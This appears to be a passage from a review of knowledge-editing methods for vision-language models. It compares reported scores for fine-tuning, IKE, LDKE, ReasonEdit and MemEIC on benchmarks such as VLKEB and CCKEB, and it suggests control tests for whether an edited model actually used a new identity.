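For BLIP2-OPT, the two scores for each of fine-tuning, IKE and MSCKE average exactly to the specificity that Zeng and colleagues reported, so these scores probably come from the same runs.

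Fine-tuning BLIP2-OPT's language model made it give the new answer to 100 percent of the edited questions and 99.96 percent of reworded ones, but the model answered only 12.6 percent of related questions correctly. The edit also changed nearly two thirds of its answers to unrelated questions about the same picture. So the model was probably repeating the new answer to many questions, rather than still recognizing the picture as it did before the edit.

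LDKE did best on related questions for all three models. It gave the new answer for 95 to 97 percent of the edited questions and 91 to 97 percent of reworded ones. But in InternVL3.5, it changed more than three quarters of the answers to unrelated questions about the edited picture, even though it changed none in the text-only locality test.

The comparison doesn't include the unedited models, so it's hard to tell how much of any score on related questions comes from the edit. MSCKE succeeded on only 68 percent of the edits to InternVL3.5 but scored 69.0 percent on related questions, close to the best result. An unedited InternVL3.5 can probably answer many of those questions already. Most of FGVEdit's questions are also about visible things, so they test whether a model describes one picture coherently, not whether the edit changed a fact about an entity.

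On VLKEB, whose edits do concern entities, Gu and colleagues asked the edited models for one fact about the new entity. LDKE changed the identity in about 97 percent of cases, but Gemma 3 answered only 45.2 percent of these questions correctly and InternVL3.5 only 18.6 percent. IKE had the next-highest scores, 43.9 and 13.7 percent. MMKE-Bench found similarly little improvement on questions that build on the edited fact.

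### Writing out the reasons for an edit

One response is to give the editor the related facts as well. In *ReasonEdit*, a person who corrects a model's answer also writes short statements that lead to the right one. For example, someone correcting an answer about the Space Needle might write that the tower has a saucer-shaped top and that Seattle built it for the 1962 World's Fair. The method stores each statement with the part of the picture it describes. When a new question and picture are similar enough to the stored entries, it adds the five closest entries' text to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same.

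*ReasonEdit* tests this with rationale generality, which is accuracy on new questions that need only some of the statements, such as which event the tower was built for. The multiple-choice questions come from A-OKVQA and FVQA, two datasets with human-written explanations. Across four models, the method raised accuracy from 58–63 percent to 77–86 percent on A-OKVQA and from 73–80 percent to 81–88 percent on FVQA. On A-OKVQA, fine-tuning on the new answer lowered accuracy to 22–34 percent, while IKE reached 66–77 percent when given the same statements.

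The improvement comes almost entirely from the extra text. When the researchers stored only the corrected answers, LLaVA-1.5 scored 65 percent on these questions, compared with 87 percent when they stored only the statements. Correcting an answer did little to update related facts, so the researchers had to supply those separately. Because the method retrieves these facts as text, the result doesn't show whether a change to the model's weights could spread to them.

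### Combining a new identity with a new fact

*MemEIC* (Seong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can use two edits together. Its benchmark, CCKEB, adds a factual edit to each identity edit in VLKEB. For example, if a model mistakes Donald Trump for Boris Johnson in a photograph, the first edit corrects the identity to Trump, and the second updates Trump from the 45th to the 47th president. The model then has to say which position the person in the photograph recently assumed. Compositional reliability is the share of these combined questions that the model answers correctly.

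The editor MemEIC stores identity edits and fact edits in separate memories and trains a small adapter for each kind. GPT-4o splits each question into a part about the picture and a part about the fact. MemEIC retrieves the identity first and uses it to find the fact. When a question needs both, another module adjusts attention so that information from the two adapters can combine.

Seong and colleagues made 500 edits in a row and tested each one immediately and after up to 100 further edits. Averaged over these delays, MemEIC's compositional reliability in LLaVA-1.5 was 80.6 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning with a single adapter and about 48 percent for WISE. Tested separately, MemEIC's identity edits worked 98.9 percent of the time and its fact edits 92.5 percent. If those failures were independent and the model always combined the two edits correctly, it would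 have scored about 91 percent, so combining them seems to cause some extra errors.

Separate adapters preserved 18 percentage points more of the answers to unrelated text questions than a shared adapter did, but without retrieval they scored lower on the combined questions (70.1 percent versus 77.5 percent). The connecting module made up for the lower score. With it and retrieval that always found the right edits, the score was 99.2 percent immediately and 97.0 percent after 100 further edits. Without adapters, the score with the same retrieval was 64.9 percent, so having both facts in the prompt was often not enough for LLaVA to combine them.

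A correct answer still doesn't prove that the model used the new identity. The expected answer is the same as in the fact edit, and the two questions share most of their words, so a model could answer "47th president" without using the identity of the person in the photograph. Seong and colleagues could check this by making only the fact edit, or by asking the same question about a photograph of someone else. An equivalent test for the Space Needle would edit a model to identify it as the CN Tower and to place the CN Tower in Montreal, then ask for the city with a photograph of a third tower. If the model answers "Montreal" for that tower too, the words of the question are enough to produce the answer.
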